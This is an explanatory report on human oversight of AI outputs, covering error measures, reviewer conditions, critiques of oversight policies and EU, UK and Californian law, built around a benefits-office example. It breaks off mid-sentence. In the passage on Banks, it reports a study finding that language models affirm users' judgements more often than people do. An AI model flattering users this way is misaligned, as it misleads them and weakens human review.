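# Human oversight of AI outputs: verification, auditing, metering and monitoring

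## What does it mean to oversee an AI system's outputs?

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate work of watching an AI system and stepping in where necessary to reduce harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, emphasises that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. If a customer happens to notice a chatbot's mistake, that is useful, but the company that runs the chatbot cannot count it as oversight.

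People mostly oversee an AI system's outputs, meaning anything it produces that someone may act on, such as an answer, a decision, a piece of code or a mathematical proof. Actions count too, since many systems now work as agents that carry out steps themselves, such as sending a message or changing a file. An output is right or wrong only relative to a standard. For a decision on a welfare claim, the standard is the regulations and the facts of the case.

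### Why wrong outputs are hard to see

A language model writes false sentences by the same process as true ones. Both have the same grammar, layout and tone of confidence, so readers can't easily tell from the writing alone which are false.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often errors pass without comment. They took 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to label those that contained a failure. About 63% did. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, such as a complaint, a correction or an expression of annoyance. Some of these users accepted a confident wrong answer, others received a plausible reply to a question they had not asked, and many left. A company that relied on complaints would have caught 12% of the failures (the remaining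 9% were mixed cases).

The 79% figure needs careful reading because a user's silence is weak evidence that they missed the error. They may have spotted it and closed the window without objecting. Most of the conversations also had only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. In the longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels also came from AI systems, and although a second model agreed with the first on 94% of cases, an expert might not have agreed with either.

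Newer models make fewer mistakes. When Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the old prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. No user saw the new answers, so that label describes only the kind of error, not how people would have reacted.

How visible an error is depends partly on who is reading. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) sorted users by their skill in working with AI and found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled, against 22.1% among the most skilled. The skilled users also had failures in more of their conversations (64%, against 24%). This is partly because they push back and refine, which exposes problems.

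People may also check an output less carefully when it looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude and compared those that produced a finished object, such as a document or an app, with those that did not. When Claude produced a finished object, users gave more instructions at the start but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or point out missing context (by 5.2). These differences are modest and only correlations. Some users may also have tested the result outside the chat, where Anthropic could not observe them.

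### A benefits office and four measures of error

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 eligibility decisions a month for a benefits office. For each claim, it reads the application and supporting documents, applies the rules and writes a letter granting or refusing the benefit. Of these drafts, 2%, or 200, refuse people who qualify or grant money to people who do not, and nobody in the office knows which drafts are wrong.

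The numbers in this example are invented, but the arrangement is real. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a tool, run by Google, that reads the record of an appeal hearing and the relevant law, then drafts a ruling that a human referee must approve. Drafting takes about five minutes, and human review adds 10 to 30. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law or failed to draw on all the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed these faults. The contract requires state workers to judge at least 90% of the rulings correct. At that minimum, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts would be wrong, so the imaginary office's system is fairly good by comparison.

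Its error rate also looks low compared with that of American food assistance, where several states use AI to flag problem cases. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, gives a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. That figure covers both overpayments and underpayments, and does not translate directly into a share of wrong decisions.

Now suppose a team of caseworkers reads all 10,000 drafts and flags 640 as wrong. Of the flagged drafts, 150 really are wrong and 490 are correct. Four measures summarize the result.

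| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that the check identifies | 150 of 200, or 75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that the check wrongly flags | 490 of 9,800, or 5% |
| Escaped errors | Wrong outputs that pass the check and go into use | 50 |

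For *N* outputs with error rate *e* and a check with catch rate *c*, the expected number of escaped errors is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), here 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 50. The false alarm rate does not appear in this formula, but it determines how much work the check creates. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even with a 5% false alarm rate, fewer than a quarter of the flagged drafts are wrong.

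The catch rate and the false alarm rate tend to rise and fall together. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting problems as a signal detection task, a model from the psychology of perception in which observers gather cues until they have enough evidence to act. A caseworker who flags a draft on the slightest doubt will catch more errors and raise more false alarms. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the caseworker needs better information or more skill in interpreting it.

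The office can count the errors its staff caught, but it doesn't know about the 50 they missed, so it cannot calculate the catch rate. A record of many corrections may mean that the reviewers are thorough or that the drafts contain many errors.

### Four methods and the questions they answer

Verification means checking whether a particular output is correct, using a procedure that does not rely on the system's own account of it. A caseworker verifies a decision to refuse a claim by adding up the claimant's income from the payslips and comparing the total with the legal limit. Reading the system's explanation and finding it sensible does not verify the decision, because the explanation may contain the same mistake.

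Auditing means examining a sample of outputs, or the process behind them, against a stated standard, usually after the fact. If the office draws 400 of last month's decisions at random and has senior staff decide them afresh, it should expect to find about eight wrong ones. This gives a rough estimate of the error rate across all 10,000 decisions, but it doesn't help wrongly refused claimants whose files were not in the sample.

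Metering measures how much the system did and for whom. The office counts requests, computing power or tokens, and may set limits on them. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and providers commonly charge by the token. A meter would show if one branch sent three times its usual number of claims through the system in a week, but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

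In monitoring, a person or program watches the system while it runs and can step in if something goes wrong. If refusals in one district double just after a software update, a supervisor can hold the letters before they go out. A monitor that tracked only refusal rates would miss a steady 2% of errors scattered across all districts, because they would cause no such jump.

Other writers divide the field differently and use the same words with other meanings. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the means of governing AI systems in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, where verification gives assurance that the evidence from monitoring is true. One example is attestation, which is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a stated computation ran on a stated system. Attestation could confirm that the benefits office's supplier used the model the office had approved, but that model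 might still have misread the payslips. From here on, "verification" means testing an output, and verification in Ansari's sense is described in full.

"Metering" has no settled definition. Ansari classifies token counting as monitoring, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make, as enforcement. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) uses the word for billing and allocating capacity. Its design has two meters for every request, one at the gateway where the request arrives and one inside the system that runs the model, and their token counts must match exactly.

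### Who watches, and from where

The people who apply these methods can play quite different roles. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 research seminar talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden set out two common terms. A human "in the loop" approves the system's output, like a caseworker in the benefits office who must sign each letter before it goes out. A human "on the loop" watches the process and can intervene, like a supervisor who sees letters going out automatically and can stop them. Claimants wait if the caseworker does nothing, whereas letters keep going out without any action from the supervisor, including the wrong ones.

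A manager who reviews aggregate results sees totals by month and region and may never open an individual file. The totals arrive too late and with too little detail for the manager to correct a letter before it is sent, but some faults show up only in aggregate. For example, a caseworker who handles a few dozen claims a day is unlikely to notice that the system refuses self-employed people slightly too often.

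Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which they illustrate with software that helps radiologists read scans. In the real-time layer, people watch the work as it happens and can halt, change or override individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and change the system or the way people work with it. For example, a developer might notice that accuracy is falling and retrain the model. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual obligations, such as a hospital's compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining.

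In the benefits office, a caseworker overrides a wrong refusal, a technical team finds out why refusals of that type keep appearing, and a compliance officer makes sure that the office meets its duties to claimants. The layers depend on each other. If the caseworker fixes the same mistake forty times and tells nobody, the technical team has nothing to investigate. The layers are roles, so one person may act in several.

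The framework is a way of describing and planning oversight. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what exposed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the problem to the other. Finding such a risk while planning is useful, but the exercise does not measure how much harm three layers prevent compared with one.

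### An older problem

Engineers and psychologists encountered the difficulty of supervising machines long before language models existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

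People are badly prepared for both. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost much of it. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average. They need time to understand the state of the process, too. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time to do this.

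Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

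Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the operator has to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Where the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot follow the decision in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear on what basis the operator should judge the result. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

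Not all of this carries over to a benefits office. Unlike an operator facing a fast chemical process, a caseworker has time to think and can use the file and the regulations to decide a claim again from scratch. The points about attention and skill are harder to dismiss. With 2% of drafts wrong, a caseworker will read an average of 49 correct ones for each mistake, and a better system would make mistakes rarer still. The first caseworkers to review AI drafts will also have years of experience deciding claims by hand, but their successors may not. Bainbridge recorded the same worry about plant operators.

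*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and designed to gather ideas for better interfaces, so they do not show how many errors such reviewers miss. But they suggest that experts asked to oversee a batch of finished work will often start by trying to redo all of it in a fraction of the time.

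## What makes human oversight more than a signature?

A caseworker's signature on a benefits letter looks the same whether she spent half an hour on the file or approved the AI's draft without reading it. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have proposed ways to tell real review from a formality. They disagree about whether to examine the reviewer's situation, the whole system of people and software, or the results.

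### Four conditions on the reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know about that action), self-control (they can carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to). The paper considers an overseer effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

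Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. People lack it if they can only watch, if their stop button is broken, or if the organisation routinely ignores their objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep can take it away, as can work too dull to hold anyone's attention. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other conditions and still override high rankings of applicants of colour.

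Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because the other conditions already cover it. Being competent at a task means, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it.

On most philosophical accounts, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they could affect it, knew enough about it and were in control of their own actions. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much a given job requires.

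### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Governments and campaigners wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed theory of what that meant. A person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to be in control. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which apply to the people and the machines together.

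The tracking condition requires the combined system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It concerns what would happen if the facts were different, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. The broadcast was a recording of last year's final, shown because rain had stopped play, but Federer does go on to win this year's final. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

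For a benefits decision, tracking comes down to two conditional statements:

- If the claimant qualified, the office would grant the claim.
- If the claimant did not qualify, the office would refuse it.

Both must hold across a wide range of possible cases, including ones that have not come up yet. An image classifier that has correctly labelled every photograph of a wolf or a husky so far still fails this test if it has learned to recognise the snow behind the wolves, because it would mislabel the first husky photographed in snow. A system that makes occasional errors can pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

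The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person then meets both parts of the condition, and the result is a responsibility gap.

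Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. The benefits office might satisfy tracking partly by sending the AI only simple claims, much as separate lanes would keep self-driving cars away from cyclists they can't handle. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon in an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is to blame.

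### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this.

In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the benefits system might pass a claim to a caseworker when the payslips conflict with the declared income. The caseworker has to understand the situation well enough to take over safely. The system also has to detect when a case is beyond its competence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that it will. Unless designers have built in a way for it to defer to a person, a system may continue despite high uncertainty.

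Error detection is harder because nothing alerts the caseworker, who has to find the wrong drafts among the right ones and decide whether to override them. Success depends on how easy the errors are to spot, how good the caseworker is at spotting them, and whether an override takes effect before the letter goes out.

For synergy, the caseworker must also leave correct drafts alone. Ideally, the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the AI alone would get 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong and caseworkers alone would get 300 wrong, the pair meets that standard only if they issue fewer than 200 wrong decisions.

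The EDPS says this is difficult to achieve in practice, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing expected an automatic system to handle routine stabiliser adjustments and pilots to handle anything unusual. But the pilots had too little information and training to override the system easily in an emergency, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

Dividing the work differently between the AI and the person can improve results. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose freely.

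### Four reviewers in the benefits office

Suppose a caseworker has 20 seconds for each draft. That is enough time to notice a letter addressed to the wrong person, but not to add up six months of payslips. Sterz and colleagues would say that she lacks epistemic access to most of the errors that matter. The time an overseer needs depends on the task. A factory worker who sees a robot about to injure someone can hit the stop button in an instant and still count as an effective overseer. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

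The hurried caseworker earns partial credit on the outcome test. If she corrects the 20 most glaring of the 200 wrong drafts, she averts some harm. But if she also overturns 30 correct drafts, 210 wrong decisions go out instead of 200, and her review has made the results worse, assuming all the errors are equally serious.

A second caseworker has plenty of time but sees only the AI's summary of each claim. If the AI misreads a payslip, the summary contains the same mistake, and she approves the refusal as she would have if the figure were right. She is in the same position as the tennis fan. With an error rate of 2%, most of what she approves is correct, but her approval adds almost nothing. Her oversight fails on all three accounts for this kind of error, though she might still catch a summary that contradicts itself. There may also be a responsibility gap, because the supplier knows that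 its summaries are sometimes wrong and expects the office to check them, while the caseworker accepts responsibility for decisions whose weaknesses she can't see.

The accounts disagree about a third caseworker, who has the time and the files but whose manager marks her down whenever she overrules the AI. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that exist only in appearance from those that are real but unattractive. Overruling the AI seems to be a real option for her, even if it leads to a bad appraisal, so she keeps her causal power. But her intentions suffer, because she starts to avoid overrides she would have to justify. On their formula, she is ineffective but still morally responsible for the errors she lets through.

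This seems harsh. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility that excuses people who act under coercive threats, though a bad appraisal may be too mild to count as one. Their account also directs attention to the manager. The office may be tracking human reasons, but they are the manager's reasons for wanting few overrides.

Both versions of this problem have occurred in public administration. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override its classifications, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Where managers forbade it, advisers had no causal power. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong debt notices, but according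 to the EDPS, they processed many without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume.

Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect, even without a target or penalty. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

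The fourth caseworker is competent, has time and the full file, and can overrule the AI without penalty. She never finds an error because there are none to find. She may meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The office also passes the tracking test if she would have stopped a wrong draft. But if the outcome test counts only harm actually prevented, she has achieved nothing. The results conflict less if "likelihood" refers to the future, since a software update could introduce errors next month. She is then valuable as a safeguard against errors that have not yet occurred.

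Her record cannot show whether she would catch an error, because it would look the same if she had stopped reading months ago. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". People in badly designed jobs may also override correct outputs to feel needed. The office could test her by slipping in a few drafts it knows are wrong.

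### Green's argument against oversight policies

Some official bodies would judge the fourth caseworker by how often she disagrees with the AI. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that European and British data protection bodies advised treating decisions as fully automated if reviewers agreed with the system too often. He considers this a mistake because an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

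Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy materials and found two flaws. First, the policies ask people to do things that, according to most of the evidence, they can't do reliably. Reviewers tend to defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations of how the system reached its answer can increase their trust even when the answer is wrong. The second flaw follows from the first. Because a human is supposedly checking, officials and the public feel safe adopting systems they would otherwise reject.

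Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a tool that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the tool can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

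He acknowledges that research may improve human review. For example, results can be better when people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's. But he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, partly because, as Bainbridge argued, people cannot easily check a system chosen to outperform them. Even perfect reviewers would not help where the use itself is unjust, as he believes police facial recognition is, and by removing errors they would make such a system easier to defend.

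Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify in writing that its use is appropriate. Green rules out some uses. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement may make decisions worse.

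If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show by experiment that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing this on laypeople first, then practitioners. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's case and can refuse permission. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

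In the benefits office, calculating income from payslips takes little judgement, but deciding whether someone's hardship is exceptional takes a lot. Green's proposal might therefore let the AI calculate income but not decide on hardship. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where nobody can look up the right answer at the time. A caseworker can often check the AI's answer against the payslips, so his pessimism applies less strongly to her.

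### Blame without control

Oversight policies also affect who takes the blame. Green describes a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

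He relies here on M. C. Elish, who calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having little control over what happened.

Sterz and colleagues' account explains why such blame is misplaced. The hurried caseworker and the one who sees only summaries lack the knowledge that moral responsibility requires, at least for errors they could not have seen. Tracing the error back to an earlier choice can show who was responsible instead. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame for choosing to drink. In the same way, the manager who set the 20-second limit may be responsible for a wrong refusal.

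Reviewers can still be at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible. A caseworker who knows that 20 seconds is too short should say so.

People's own sense of responsibility also seems to depend on whether they had a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw an AI system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. The experiment shows how participants saw their role, not how much blame they deserved.

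In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) asks why regulators keep requiring oversight despite such criticism, and suggests that researchers have wrongly treated it as a single thing. The overseer may legally be a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain, and each arrangement distributes accountability differently. Managers use oversight partly to balance efficiency, compliance and liability. On this view, a human signature may still be useful to the office even if no errors are caught, because it settles who is accountable for the decision.

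### Replies to Green

One reply is that nobody should expect a human reviewer to make a bad system safe. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of risk management, and the EDPS says that it should complement careful testing and design rather than make up for their absence. The disagreement with Green is partly about definitions. He uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, whereas Gaube and colleagues also include their systemic and compliance layers. Much of what Green calls institutional oversight would fit within their framework.

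The two views still differ on the burden of proof. Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency had shown that people could oversee it and the public had agreed. An agency can describe oversight as one layer among several without meeting either condition, and when there are several overseers, each may leave the problem to another, as in the hiring case.

Others reply that reviewers often fail because their jobs are badly designed. Sterz and colleagues recommend work that is varied, feels significant, allows some autonomy and provides feedback. Faas and colleagues connect such features to the four conditions. For example, reviewers who see their contribution as meaningful should be better able to influence the system, and stimulating work should help them stay attentive. These links come from theory and design workshops, so they are hypotheses about what would reduce errors.

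In the benefits office, the first two caseworkers need more time and the original documents, which the office can provide at a cost. The third needs her manager to stop penalising overrides, and improving her screen would not change that.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) also looks beyond the individual reviewer. Drawing on sociological research, she argues that professionals develop and maintain their expertise through relationships with other people, so their ability to oversee an AI system depends on those relationships too. She singles out the relationships among the professionals who use the system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

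AI may weaken the first of these. A caseworker who is unsure about a claim might once have asked a colleague, but a confident, well-written draft can make asking seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. She infers that professionals who rely on such systems may become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues. This is plausible, but the study did not test it or measure how well anyone oversaw an AI system.

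A checklist for one reviewer can easily miss such relationships. A caseworker could meet all four conditions and still not know that three colleagues had each corrected the same mistake that morning.

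## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems. Under data protection law, a human reviewer can instead free an organisation from obligations, because special protections apply to decisions that a machine makes alone. A company may then be tempted to add a reviewer mainly to avoid those protections, so legislators and courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough.

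### What the AI Act's overseer must be able to do

The AI Act distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. Most of the Act's detailed requirements concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The benefits office's drafting system would normally count as high-risk.

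Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
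- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence says it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

These are all things the overseer must be able to do. If a caseworker can open the payslips and reverse a refusal, the system may satisfy Article 14 even if she never does either.

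The item on automation bias places a duty on the provider rather than the caseworker. The provider must make it possible for her to be aware of the bias. A warning in the training material might be enough, and the Act does not require anyone to show that the warning makes reviewers less likely to follow bad advice. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 fails to address the complacency that accurate systems encourage.

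Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Suppose each of them catches 75% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 6.25%. But if they look at the same blurred photograph, or the second knows that the first has agreed, they tend to miss the same ones, and the share that both miss could approach 25%.

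The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, and a false match can do particular harm in these areas because it may lead to an arrest.

### What the deployer owes the overseer

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement comes closest to regulating the manager in the benefits office. A manager who marks staff down for overruling the AI arguably denies them authority, and one who allows 20 seconds per draft arguably denies them support. But the Act does not define these words, and Article 26 does not mention time.

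The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists other duties for deployers. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Logs could be valuable evidence about reviewers if they record when a caseworker opened a file and when she approved the draft.

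The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that some teams asked to document their oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether those people have training or time.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace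 period for some systems already on the market.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so standards could define "effective" oversight more precisely. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

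### Text that a person has reviewed

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label it if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission (2026), in guidelines on Article 50, defines human review as deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Spelling corrections, cursory approval and review by another AI system do not count. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. The responsible person or organisation should be publicly identifiable and easy to contact.

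This duty does not cover letters to claimants, because they are private correspondence. But if the benefits office publishes an AI-written guide to who qualifies for help, it must either label the guide as AI-written or have someone check it and take responsibility for it.

These guidelines are stricter than Article 14 about what reviewers do. An editor who could have checked the facts but chose not to would not meet them. Falling short matters less, though, because the publisher can add a label instead. The guidelines also have a weaker status than the Act. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but they become applicable only when it formally adopts them in all EU languages, according to an accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026). Article 50 applies whether or not the guidelines have been adopted.

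### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a benefit. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

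Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities took the view that token human involvement is not enough to escape it. Otherwise, an organisation could pay someone to press a button. According to the authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

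The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it merely produced information and that the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan because of a low score.

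The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract. Otherwise, the law would leave a gap, because the agency would owe no explanation if it had not made the final decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling does not specify how much reliance is too much. The EDPS, whose briefing explicitly avoids legal interpretation, suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly. One of the briefing's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the rating.

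Article 22 still has its original wording, but the European Commission has proposed amending it in a separate package, also called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that an early compromise text from the member states had dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step is negotiation between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

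### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't specify what a reviewer must read or know, but it allows ministers to set out by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

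British law now permits more automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive information such as health data, and these limits would matter for disability benefits.

California's privacy regulator wrote a more detailed test. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for it. A business that wants its decisions to count as having human involvement needs a reviewer who meets three conditions:

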